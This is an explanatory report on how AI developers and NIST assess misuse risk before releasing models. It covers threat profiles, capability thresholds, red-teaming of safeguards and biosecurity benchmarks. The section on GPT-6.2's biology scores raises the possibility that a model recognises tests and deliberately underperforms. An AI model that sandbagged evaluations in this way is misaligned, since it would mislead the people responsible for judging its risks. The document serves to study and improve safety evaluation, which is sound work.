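# How AI companies measure misuse risk before releasing a model

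## What does it mean to measure the misuse risk of releasing an AI model?

Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use an AI model to cause harm, for example to break into computer systems or make a weapon. It depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have committed to assessing this risk before they release a model. A release can be a chat service, a paid service that other companies' software connects to, or a file that anyone can download.

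These models are general-purpose. The same capabilities that help a network engineer or a chemistry student can also help someone who intends harm, and no developer can list in advance every use that people will find. The clearest official account of how to assess this risk is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful ends, and a "foundation model" is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks.

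### From ability to harm

A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, for what purpose, by which steps and with what harm. For example, it might describe a small criminal gang that wants to lock up a hospital's files and demand a ransom. NIST calls this description a "threat profile" and recommends that developers list such profiles before they train a model, noting for each step whether the model's abilities matter to it. One ability can belong to several profiles, since a gang and a foreign state could both use a tool that finds security flaws automatically, but in different ways.

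To see why the steps matter, suppose the attack has four steps, all four must succeed, and the gang's chance of success at each does not depend on the others.

| Step | Gang alone | Model improves the emails | Model helps inside the network | Same help, but the hospital keeps offline backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get in through a deceptive email | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread to the main servers | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
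| Put the data beyond recovery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| Collect the ransom and get away | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 1% | 1.8% | 5% | 0.5% |

A model that writes excellent deceptive emails would get an alarming score on a test of email writing, but the whole attack's chance of success stays below 2% because the gang could already do that step fairly well. A model that helps with the step that used to stop the gang raises the chance fivefold. Offline backups then reduce it to below what it was before the gang had any model.

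A model's ability is only one part of the risk. NIST notes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A criminal gang also needs servers and a way to move money. Someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon needs materials and equipment, and controls on those materials may affect the danger more than the model's abilities do. The risk also depends on how many people would try, what their motives are, and how well society can defend itself. A fivefold rise in the chance of success is more dangerous if hundreds of gangs are interested than if only one is.

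Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. If an older model, free to download, already raises the gang's chance from 1% to 3%, and the new model raises it to 5%, the new model adds two percentage points, not four. NIST's guide applies only to this added risk. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes.

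Comparing a new model with what is already on the market is sensible, but if every developer does this, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking serious. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For example, OpenAI defines its threshold for help with known biological and chemical threats relative to the tools available in 2021.

A safeguard is any measure that hinders misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs called classifiers that scan requests and answers, ban accounts, or limit who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards and the form of release. If the safeguards let the gang use the new model in only one out of four attempts, and it uses the older model in the rest, its chance of success is 3.5%, half a percentage point higher than it would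 be without the release.

Developers seldom have dependable figures of this kind for a real attack. NIST lists several reasons. A company may be unable to imitate an attacker's time, resources and specialist knowledge, and realistically rehearsing an attack may be too dangerous or unethical. Results also transfer poorly from one setting to another. For example, an inexpensive test can suggest a dangerous ability that a more rigorous one fails to confirm. Companies therefore mostly measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and infer the risk from those measurements and what they know or assume about the outside world.

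### The US guide to misuse risk

The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that dealt with advanced AI, published a first draft of the guide in July 2024 and a second, numbered NIST AI 800-1, in January 2025. More than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The second draft covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual imagery of children or of adults who have not consented.

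It is less clear which models it covers. The definition, taken from a presidential executive order, requires at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) and high performance, or the potential for it, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments on the first draft, estimated that at least 180 published models already met the criteria for size and training. They thought few of those, if any, presented serious risks at the time. So whether a model meets the definition depends on whether it has dangerous abilities, which a developer has to test for.

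The guide has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. The developer forecasts what the planned model will be able to do, writes the threat profiles and estimates the likelihood and impact of each harm.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer decides which safeguards each anticipated ability would call for, and how it will make decisions about release.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary. This concerns theft, including theft by insiders.
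4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments. "Deployment" is the usual word for putting a model into use.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse once people are using the model.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices, through public reports among other means.

Objective 4 contains two practices. The first, Practice 4.1, is capability evaluation, which means testing what the model can do on tasks relevant to a threat profile. For the hospital case, evaluators might test the model on a purpose-built practice network. NIST suggests starting with cheap, automated tests, which may be enough to indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. The guide's appendix sorts the possible tests by setting, grading method and closeness to the real misuse.

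NIST also wants evaluators to get the best performance they can out of the model by adjusting the instructions, adding software tools or training it further. This is called elicitation, and doing too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the score. They should also check whether test questions appeared in the training data, since the model may have memorized the answers, and compare their results with what people have done with similar models already in use.

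For each threat profile, the records should include the tasks, the results and a representative sample of the test data. NIST asks for a description of the method that is full enough for someone else to repeat the test. It also asks for an analysis of how the tasks relate to the misuse in question, with the uncertainties stated. Without that analysis, a reader can see how many exercises a model solved but can't tell what the score implies about the risk to a hospital, for example.

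NIST's Practice 4.2 is to red-team a model's safeguards. A red team acts as an attacker and tries to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. NIST recommends giving the team a specific goal, or a substitute task no harder than the real harm, so that failure at the substitute is evidence that the team would also fail at the real task. The members should have the right expertise, some independence from the developer, a reason to succeed, and at least as much knowledge of the system as an attacker would have.

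Real attackers may have months while a red team has only days, so NIST suggests making the team's job easier, for instance by giving it more access or splitting a complex task into pieces. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product, because a weakness may appear at one level and not at another. For every exercise, the developer should record the risk it addresses, its goal, the participants and their expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. The developer should also summarize the results and include the team's own interpretation of them. Readers need these details to interpret a failed attack, which shows little if the team had only an afternoon.

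NIST intends these records either for internal use or for sharing outside the company, and accepts that some details are too sensitive to publish. A developer could therefore follow both practices carefully and still disclose little to the public.

The developer uses these measurements in Objective 5, where it puts in place safeguards proportionate to the risk, with evidence that they work, and then assesses the residual risk of the planned release. If it adds safeguards in response to what it finds, NIST suggests red-teaming the model again with them in place. If the risk is still too high, the developer should consider delaying the release or changing it, for example by offering the model only to a limited group of users. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety for error and for what attackers will learn later.

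The guide leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much. NIST asks the developer to record why it judged the risk to be within its own tolerance, and notes that such tolerances may reflect legal obligations. Two companies could therefore get identical results from identical tests and make opposite decisions about release while both following the guide.

Developers could also ignore the guide, which is voluntary. NIST presents its practices as examples that a developer may replace with others. The guide also seems never to have got past the draft stage. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, a timeline of the two drafts, ends with the close of public comments on 15 March 2025. In a March 2026 overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) covers three later documents in the same series but omits this one. Neither source mentions a final version, though this does not prove that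 NIST abandoned the guide.

NIST has since drafted guidance on particular kinds of test. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on automated tests with fixed sets of tasks. In November, NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means the improvement in a person's performance when a model helps. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The institute behind the 2025 guide is now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It evaluates companies' models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and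 chemical weapons.

### The companies' own frameworks

Companies set out their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous abilities to tests, safeguards and conditions for release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's survey of the frameworks.

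Most of these frameworks share an if-then form. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability the company defined beforehand, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. If it cannot provide them, it holds back the release and in some cases also stops development. According to METR, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting a release, but only eight contain both. Seven include a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. The lack of one in the other five is a real gap, because a threshold offers little protection if weak tests keep a model's score below it.

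A model's capability is only one part of its misuse risk, but Schuett and colleagues urged NIST to make room in its guide for capability thresholds. They argued that a developer should not decide on release by comparing an estimate of the probability and severity of harm with a fixed limit. The practical case for using capability is strong, because a company can test whether its model can get through a practice network but can only guess how many gangs will try the same on a hospital. The company must still rely on guesswork to choose the threshold, however. If it misjudges which step is holding attackers back, it will set the threshold in the wrong place, and careful testing afterwards will not reveal the mistake.

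All twelve companies' frameworks also allow for revisions, so the thresholds can change. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set and assess their thresholds, but the developers still choose the thresholds themselves.

For each AI model, developers start with a threat model, then test what the AI model can do, test its safeguards, judge the remaining risk, decide whether and how to release it, and publish a report. They often go back a step, for instance to repair the safeguards after a red team breaks through them. Errors in early steps tend to carry forward into later ones. If nobody at the company thought of the gang, nobody tested the model on the gang's hardest step, and the published report will contain nothing about hospitals.

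## How does a written commitment become an evaluation plan?

A company needs an evaluation plan to find out whether a model has reached a threshold in the company's safety framework. The plan lists the tests, the scores that would trigger action, and the versions of the model to test. Planners start with the harms they want to prevent and the people who might cause them. They then identify the steps where those people get stuck and choose tasks that represent those steps.

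### Choosing the harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a harm must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a path from the model's ability to the damage. Evaluators must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that the attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with, for example, the tools available in 2021. The damage must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

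OpenAI tracks three categories on this basis: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The third mostly concerns human control of AI, not misuse. The misuse domains in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in a lower tier of "research categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

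Requiring that a harm be measurable makes sense, because a threshold without a test can't trigger anything. But it also keeps a harm off the tracked list if nobody knows how to test for it, however severe it might be. Companies research such harms instead of setting thresholds for them.

A company can commit to addressing a harm and still run few tests for it. OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole category because it reasons that biological threats could be more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore stay below the category's threshold.

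### Finding where an attacker is stuck

The hospital example showed why a plan should focus on the step that holds attackers back. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three profiles of attackers outside governments: an organized violent group with some funding and perhaps a laboratory, an individual with a doctorate or similar expertise, and a lone person or small group with little expertise or money.

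NIST then sorts the barriers these people face into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical barriers include the hands-on skill that scientists rarely write down and the ability to diagnose a failed experiment. Operational barriers include equipment, money and the checks that suppliers make on customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult. A model can explain a failed experiment much more easily than it can supply a laboratory, though it might help someone work out the minimum equipment they need. It might also make the project look manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up.

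How much a model matters can therefore vary greatly between attacker profiles. Help with troubleshooting an experiment, for example, may add little to a state weapons programme that already employs people who can do it. NIST recommends ranking scenarios by the severity of the harm, how much difference a model would make, and how likely models are to overcome the barriers in the period under study. Developers seldom know who is planning an attack, so NIST advises them to work with government agencies. Even those agencies have few past attacks from which to estimate a baseline.

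Google derives its thresholds from this kind of analysis. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. If the set omits an ability that attackers need, harmless models will reach the threshold, and if it includes one they don't need, a dangerous model could stay below it.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

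OpenAI sets two thresholds in each tracked category. A High model would "significantly increase existing risk vectors", while a Critical model would create a new kind of threat. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the novice could have got anyway. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

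In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate entire operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It counts as Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can invent and carry out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal.

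Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in its third version, makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers known weapons and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones, so a model can cross the first without crossing the second. Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant risks. So far, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are the only misuse domain with a Tracked Capability Level.

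Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which partly informed OpenAI's five criteria, based its risk test in the 2025 version on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. The word "uniquely" makes that test hard to meet, because if two companies' models could both enable the same attack, neither would enable it uniquely.

These thresholds describe the actual danger, and they remain valid when a company replaces an old test with a better one. But a test result alone cannot determine what counts as "meaningful" help or how many systems are "many". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paraphrases the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". The framework's own wording is narrower, since it specifies flaws "of all severity levels" and systems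 that are critical as well as hardened. A reader with only the scores could argue for or against the classification, depending on how strictly they read those words. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, particularly those for cybersecurity.

OpenAI may soon change the wording of its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite already in progress. The High and Critical levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical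 in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a numeric criterion: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning dangerous requests that it ought to refuse. A number settles some disputes that words can't. Given the queries and the grading rules, two people should agree on whether a model passed, and the company can't relax the standard without visibly changing the figure.

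A standard can specify a number and still be unsafe. If an attacker can rephrase a request 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time, but in that case the average doesn't show which ones it answers. If the test has only 100 queries, a model that would answer 8% of such queries in the long run still has about a 9% chance of passing. The criterion also measures refusals rather than ability. A model could be very capable of helping someone make weapons and still pass comfortably, as long as nobody found a way round its refusals.

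A threshold described in words needs more concrete criteria before a company can apply it. Google uses "alert thresholds", which may combine test scores with expert assessments and other information. They are designed so that a model triggers one before it reaches the Critical Capability Level and before the next full assessment is due. Google then studies how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, its response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the test was too easy, but it also allows the company to respond to a warning by changing what triggers it, so the reasons for any change matter as much as the original score.

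### A menu of tests

Appendix C of NIST's guide helps planners choose tests. It breaks the design of a test into five decisions, each with several options.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Environment | Written questions; questions with software tools; a working computer; conversation with people; a physical setting such as a laboratory; a simulation |
| Grading | A known correct answer; judgement against a marking guide; a measurable effect, such as whether an experiment worked |
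| Who does the task | The model alone; a person with the model's help |
| Conclusion | Absolute, about what the model could do in the world; relative to another model or to people |
| Closeness to the misuse | The same task; a safe substitute; one step of the task; a task that needs similar skills; an easier task |

These decisions depend on one another. Written questions with known answers are easy to grade, but they usually don't closely resemble the harmful task, so they tend to support only relative conclusions, such as that a model is better than its predecessor. An absolute conclusion needs a task much like the real one. For the hospital attack, that might mean an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system.

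The threat model determines whether evaluators test the model alone or a person working with it. Some cyberattack steps can run without a person, so evaluators can test the model by itself. When a person and a model would share the work in ways that are hard to separate, NIST considers testing them together the only direct way to measure their joint performance. Using an AI system for grading can lower costs because it can apply an expert's marking guide to thousands of answers, but it may introduce errors of its own.

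Two tests of GPT-6.2 show how much evaluations can differ in how closely they resemble the misuse they are meant to measure. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of both. In one, by the company Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, used as safe substitutes for dangerous ones, in a simulated laboratory. In the other, EUREKA-Bench, the model had to invent new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, which evaluators graded for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI considers this a useful proxy because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

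EUREKA-Bench might well detect a general rise in inventiveness, but a planner would struggle to say what score shows that a model could devise a new weapon. NIST advises using distantly related tasks only where a large error is acceptable, such as when setting a cautious limit on what a model might do.

### Cheap tests first, and when to repeat them

NIST suggests tiered testing, which saves a great deal of effort by starting with the tests that need the fewest resources. Multiple-choice questions can run automatically on every new version of a model, whereas a laboratory study needs recruits, equipment and supervision. The order works because a poor score on a task clearly easier than the harmful one can be enough reason to stop testing. A good score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since someone can know the answers to an exam and still be unable to do the work.

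Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After a round of the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, it checks whether the new version has changed enough to matter, based on factors such as the model's size and its scores on general tests. It may then run a light version of the tests for dangerous abilities. It does a full reassessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

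General tests are a weak first filter for a model with specialized training, because such a model could improve sharply in biology and hardly at all elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows a more direct approach. The model is intended for life sciences research, and OpenAI ran a separate set of biological risk tests on it.

OpenAI also combines quick and slow tests, but partly because it releases models too often to run a slow study each time. It relies on tests that it can repeat easily, with occasional "deeper dives" to validate them. These help catch a quick test that no longer reflects the real danger. Under a purely tiered plan, nobody would notice if such a test kept giving reassuring results, because evaluators would never run the slower test that could expose the problem.

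NIST recommends testing a model during training, after training and inside the finished product, with more frequent tests if forecasts of the model's abilities are uncertain. Early tests give the company time to prepare safeguards, while later tests better reflect what users will get, because tools and extra software can make a model more capable.

As models improve, simple tests no longer provide reassurance, and the evaluation plan has to test for the next capability level. In the first system card under its 2025 framework, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High level in every category. By November 2026, the cybersecurity part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a section on tests for the Critical level and none on tests for High. The biology part had separate groups of tests for both levels.

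### From a clause to a test

Planners have to add a lot to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold in biology. The threshold defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the model's help against the 2021 baseline.

The definition of a novice determines whom to recruit, perhaps science graduates who have never done the relevant laboratory work. Because the threshold concerns known threats, the task should follow established procedures, not require volunteers to design something new. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they need a harmless organism that takes similar skill to produce. They also need a second group to attempt the task without the model, to show what novices can already do. Ideally that group would have the tools of 2021, but nobody can fully recreate them now that search engines answer questions with AI and much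 of the web contains AI-written text. Evaluators might settle for web search with the AI features turned off.

Next, they need to decide where a novice gets stuck. Suppose they conclude that novices get stuck working out why an experiment failed. They could start with written questions about faulty laboratory procedures, which test the model alone on a single step. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists several tests with a similar focus, including TroubleshootingBench and a set of questions on troubleshooting in virology. They might plan to stop testing there if the model does worse than typical novices, and to go ahead with the study with volunteers if it approaches the level of specialists.

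Suppose 10 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it. The success rate is 15 percentage points higher with the model (25% versus 10%), but with groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 30 points. Even if the rise were certain to be 15 points, the threshold doesn't define how much help is "meaningful". The planners should decide that before they see the results, because afterwards they will be under pressure to choose a figure that allows the release.

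OpenAI's early practice fell short of this ideal. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the evidence for its o1-preview model, reports that OpenAI released the model before a hands-on laboratory test had finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. It mainly argues that such tests support a claim of safety only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them, and it found neither to be evident.

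A plan also needs a rule for inconclusive results. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it had no definitive evidence that the model's reasoning version could "meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it treated the model as High and turned on the associated safeguards.

### Harms with thinner plans

Fraud, sexual abuse imagery and, at some companies, persuasion get much less of this treatment, mainly because of the level of severity the frameworks require. OpenAI set a high bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Google likewise leaves risks outside its framework to its wider safety practices.

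Fraud fits OpenAI's criteria poorly because it usually causes many separate losses, each far below the severity threshold, and because criminals could already commit it effectively with the tools of 2021. The total harm could still be large, and a framework designed around single catastrophes is likely to miss harm that grows gradually.

NIST's guide covers sexual imagery of children and of adults who haven't consented, but this imagery isn't one of OpenAI's tracked categories or a misuse domain in Google's framework. A definition of severe harm based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses captures little of the harm it causes. It is also difficult to test for directly, because a realistic test would produce the material it is meant to prevent. As a partial substitute, NIST suggests testing whether a model can generate explicit videos of adults.

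Companies disagree most about persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework had thresholds for it, but the second doesn't track it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the change, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a society-wide response, but not that this is a reason for OpenAI to stop tracking it. It argues that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. This is a convincing argument for tracking persuasion, since a company can measure a danger without dealing with it alone. Choosing a test would still be a problem, because evaluators would need to connect success at changing a few hundred volunteers' minds with harm to a country.

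Google tracks harmful manipulation, which it defines in terms of misuse that could reasonably cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's older framework has no such category, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) includes one. OpenAI published this second framework in May to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, including California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

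## How is a model's usefulness for biological and chemical weapons measured?

The quickest way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to give it written questions about biology. The most realistic way is to recruit people with almost no laboratory experience, give some of them the model, and compare how far the two groups get in the laboratory. The largest public trial of this kind took eight weeks, so companies usually have to use written or simulated work to infer what would happen in a laboratory.

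Most of these tests concern biology, which OpenAI also uses as its indicator for chemical threats. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 has no separate group of tests for chemistry, so readers can learn much less from the joint rating about chemical risk than about biological risk.

### Written questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed grading method. Some biology questions ask for facts, while others describe a failed experiment and ask for the cause. OpenAI used both kinds to evaluate its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind-6, with one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk and one "multi-select" test of virology troubleshooting. In a multi-select question, the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a question with one right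 answer out of five, so luck contributes less to the score.

Evaluators usually compare the score with that of specialists. The best models now outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning procedures and troubleshooting, according to Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

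A model that can't explain why an ordinary experiment failed is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through a harder one, so a low score on a troubleshooting test is reassuring. Evaluators call this a rule-out test. It can't rule out the risk from a model that scores higher than specialists.

A high score is harder to interpret, partly because the expert who writes a question picks out the details that matter, uses the correct terms and leaves out distractions. A novice whose cells have died may not know which details to mention, or may not notice that the model's answer is wrong. Comparing the model with specialists therefore tests whether it can give good advice, while OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a novice can do with that advice.

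Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks, a problem evaluators call saturation. If one model gets 92 out of 100 questions right and its successor gets 90, the difference could easily come from chance or from a few badly written questions.

### Written answers marked against a guide

In open-ended tests, the model has to write its own explanation or procedure. This is closer to laboratory work, where there is no list of possible answers to choose from. OpenAI's list of tests for GPT-Rosalind-6 includes an open-ended one called ProtocolQA Open-Ended (a protocol is a written laboratory procedure).

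Evaluators can mark such answers with a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain and the marks for each. They can give scientists the same questions for comparison, ideally with the same time and web access.

Partial marks can be misleading. If a procedure has ten necessary steps and the model gets nine right, it scores 90%, but anyone who followed the answer exactly would fail. Another answer might lose marks for omitting something any technician would do without being told. A rubric is more useful if it separates essential points from merely desirable ones and evaluators report how often an answer contains all the essential ones.

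A consistently low score suggests that the model can't write a workable procedure by itself, at least with the prompts and tools the evaluators gave it. A high score shows that it can write good instructions, but not that an inexperienced reader could carry them out.

### Designing and running experiments

In an agentic test, the model works through a long task by itself, using tools and responding to what happens. For example, Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated laboratory. Turner, citing the system card, reports that the task would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance after the start.

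This test is relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about models working without human intervention. But OpenAI has not yet set an "indicative threshold" for a worrying result. Scores from trained scientists using the same simulation would be a useful comparison. The simulation also assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have, so even a perfect score would only show what the model could do in favourable conditions. A poor score could be due to trouble with the simulator's controls as much as to a weak grasp of biology.

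Another test, Bio-Probe, measures how well a model judges which experiments are worth doing. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model couldn't recall them from its training data. The model received the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimated the probability that the experiment would support the hypothesis. People who judge this well waste less time on failed experiments, whether they are developing a vaccine or a weapon.

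The number of experiments is small, however. If each one tests a single hypothesis, a model that is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score between about 50% and 90% on a set of 21. Bio-Probe might detect a huge difference between two models but would probably miss a moderate one. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe, the Sequitur test and EUREKA-Bench, its test of inventiveness in computational biology, as exploratory.

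### Experts looking for new threats

In expert red-teaming, specialists judge whether the model's answers contain anything dangerous. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to obtain sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel threats. They used a "railfree" version, one without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what information the model could provide.

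According to Turner's quotation from the card, the experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. The evaluation had no numerical score and used what the experts already knew as the baseline. OpenAI published no specific findings because it thought they could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason to withhold them, but without them outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

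The exercise also doesn't fully match the Critical threshold, which concerns help to experts. OpenAI told the participating experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when first looking for ideas. An expert would give the model much more information and might need help with a plan rather than the initial idea. The result is therefore decent evidence that the model doesn't readily suggest dangerous new ideas, but weaker evidence about what a determined specialist could achieve with it.

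### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High but not Critical

Besides the biology tests for the High and Critical levels, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a third group, headed "additional informational assessments". These can reveal a trend or help OpenAI develop a better measure, but they don't have the same role in the rating as the other two groups.

The results changed little from those of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI documented in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. In thezvi's reading of the new card, scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical-level tests. Outside testers at SecureBio also found mixed changes and no distinct increase in biological capability, as they reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

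This contrasts with the model's progress in science more generally. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work on a computer. The two results are compatible, since scores on the biology tests may already be near the maximum, or the tests may depend on different skills. thezvi raises the more worrying possibility that the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms.

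A slight fall in scores on the High-level tests was unlikely to change the High rating. OpenAI first applied that rating to ChatGPT agent in 2025, as a precaution, for the same reason as with GPT-5. A model can leave the category only if OpenAI becomes confident that it does not give such help, and a small drop in test scores adds little confidence.

OpenAI's wording has become firmer since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) still described the company as "treating" its models as High in biology and chemistry. In November, OpenAI said it had "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold. Taken literally, "determined" rules out the uncertainty that "treating" allows. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but it affects how much a reader can conclude from the rating about whether the models would really help novices.

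The experts' exercise and the modest change in scores both support a rating below Critical. thezvi also doubts, though without much confidence, that the models have reached Critical in biology. But if OpenAI were as cautious about Critical as it first was about High, it would need results strong enough to rule Critical out. A test without a threshold for concern can't do that, and two experts using minimal prompts can do it only in part. The case for "not Critical" therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI weighs incomplete evidence.

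Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). The system card for Claude Mythos Preview summarizes the risk assessment in *Section 2*, which describes the model as the first that Anthropic evaluated under the third version of its policy. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on tests that rule a capability threshold in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also publishes regular Risk Reports on its whole range of models. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how that model affects the previous report.

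An overall assessment suits mixed evidence, where a model may beat specialists at answering questions but do poorly at inventing anything new. It lets Anthropic weigh each result without reducing them all to one yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's ratings are easier for outsiders to follow because a High rating requires a known level of safeguards. With an overall assessment, it is harder to tell which result would have changed the conclusion, unless the company says so beforehand.

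### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can measure uplift directly. Hong and colleagues ran one from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

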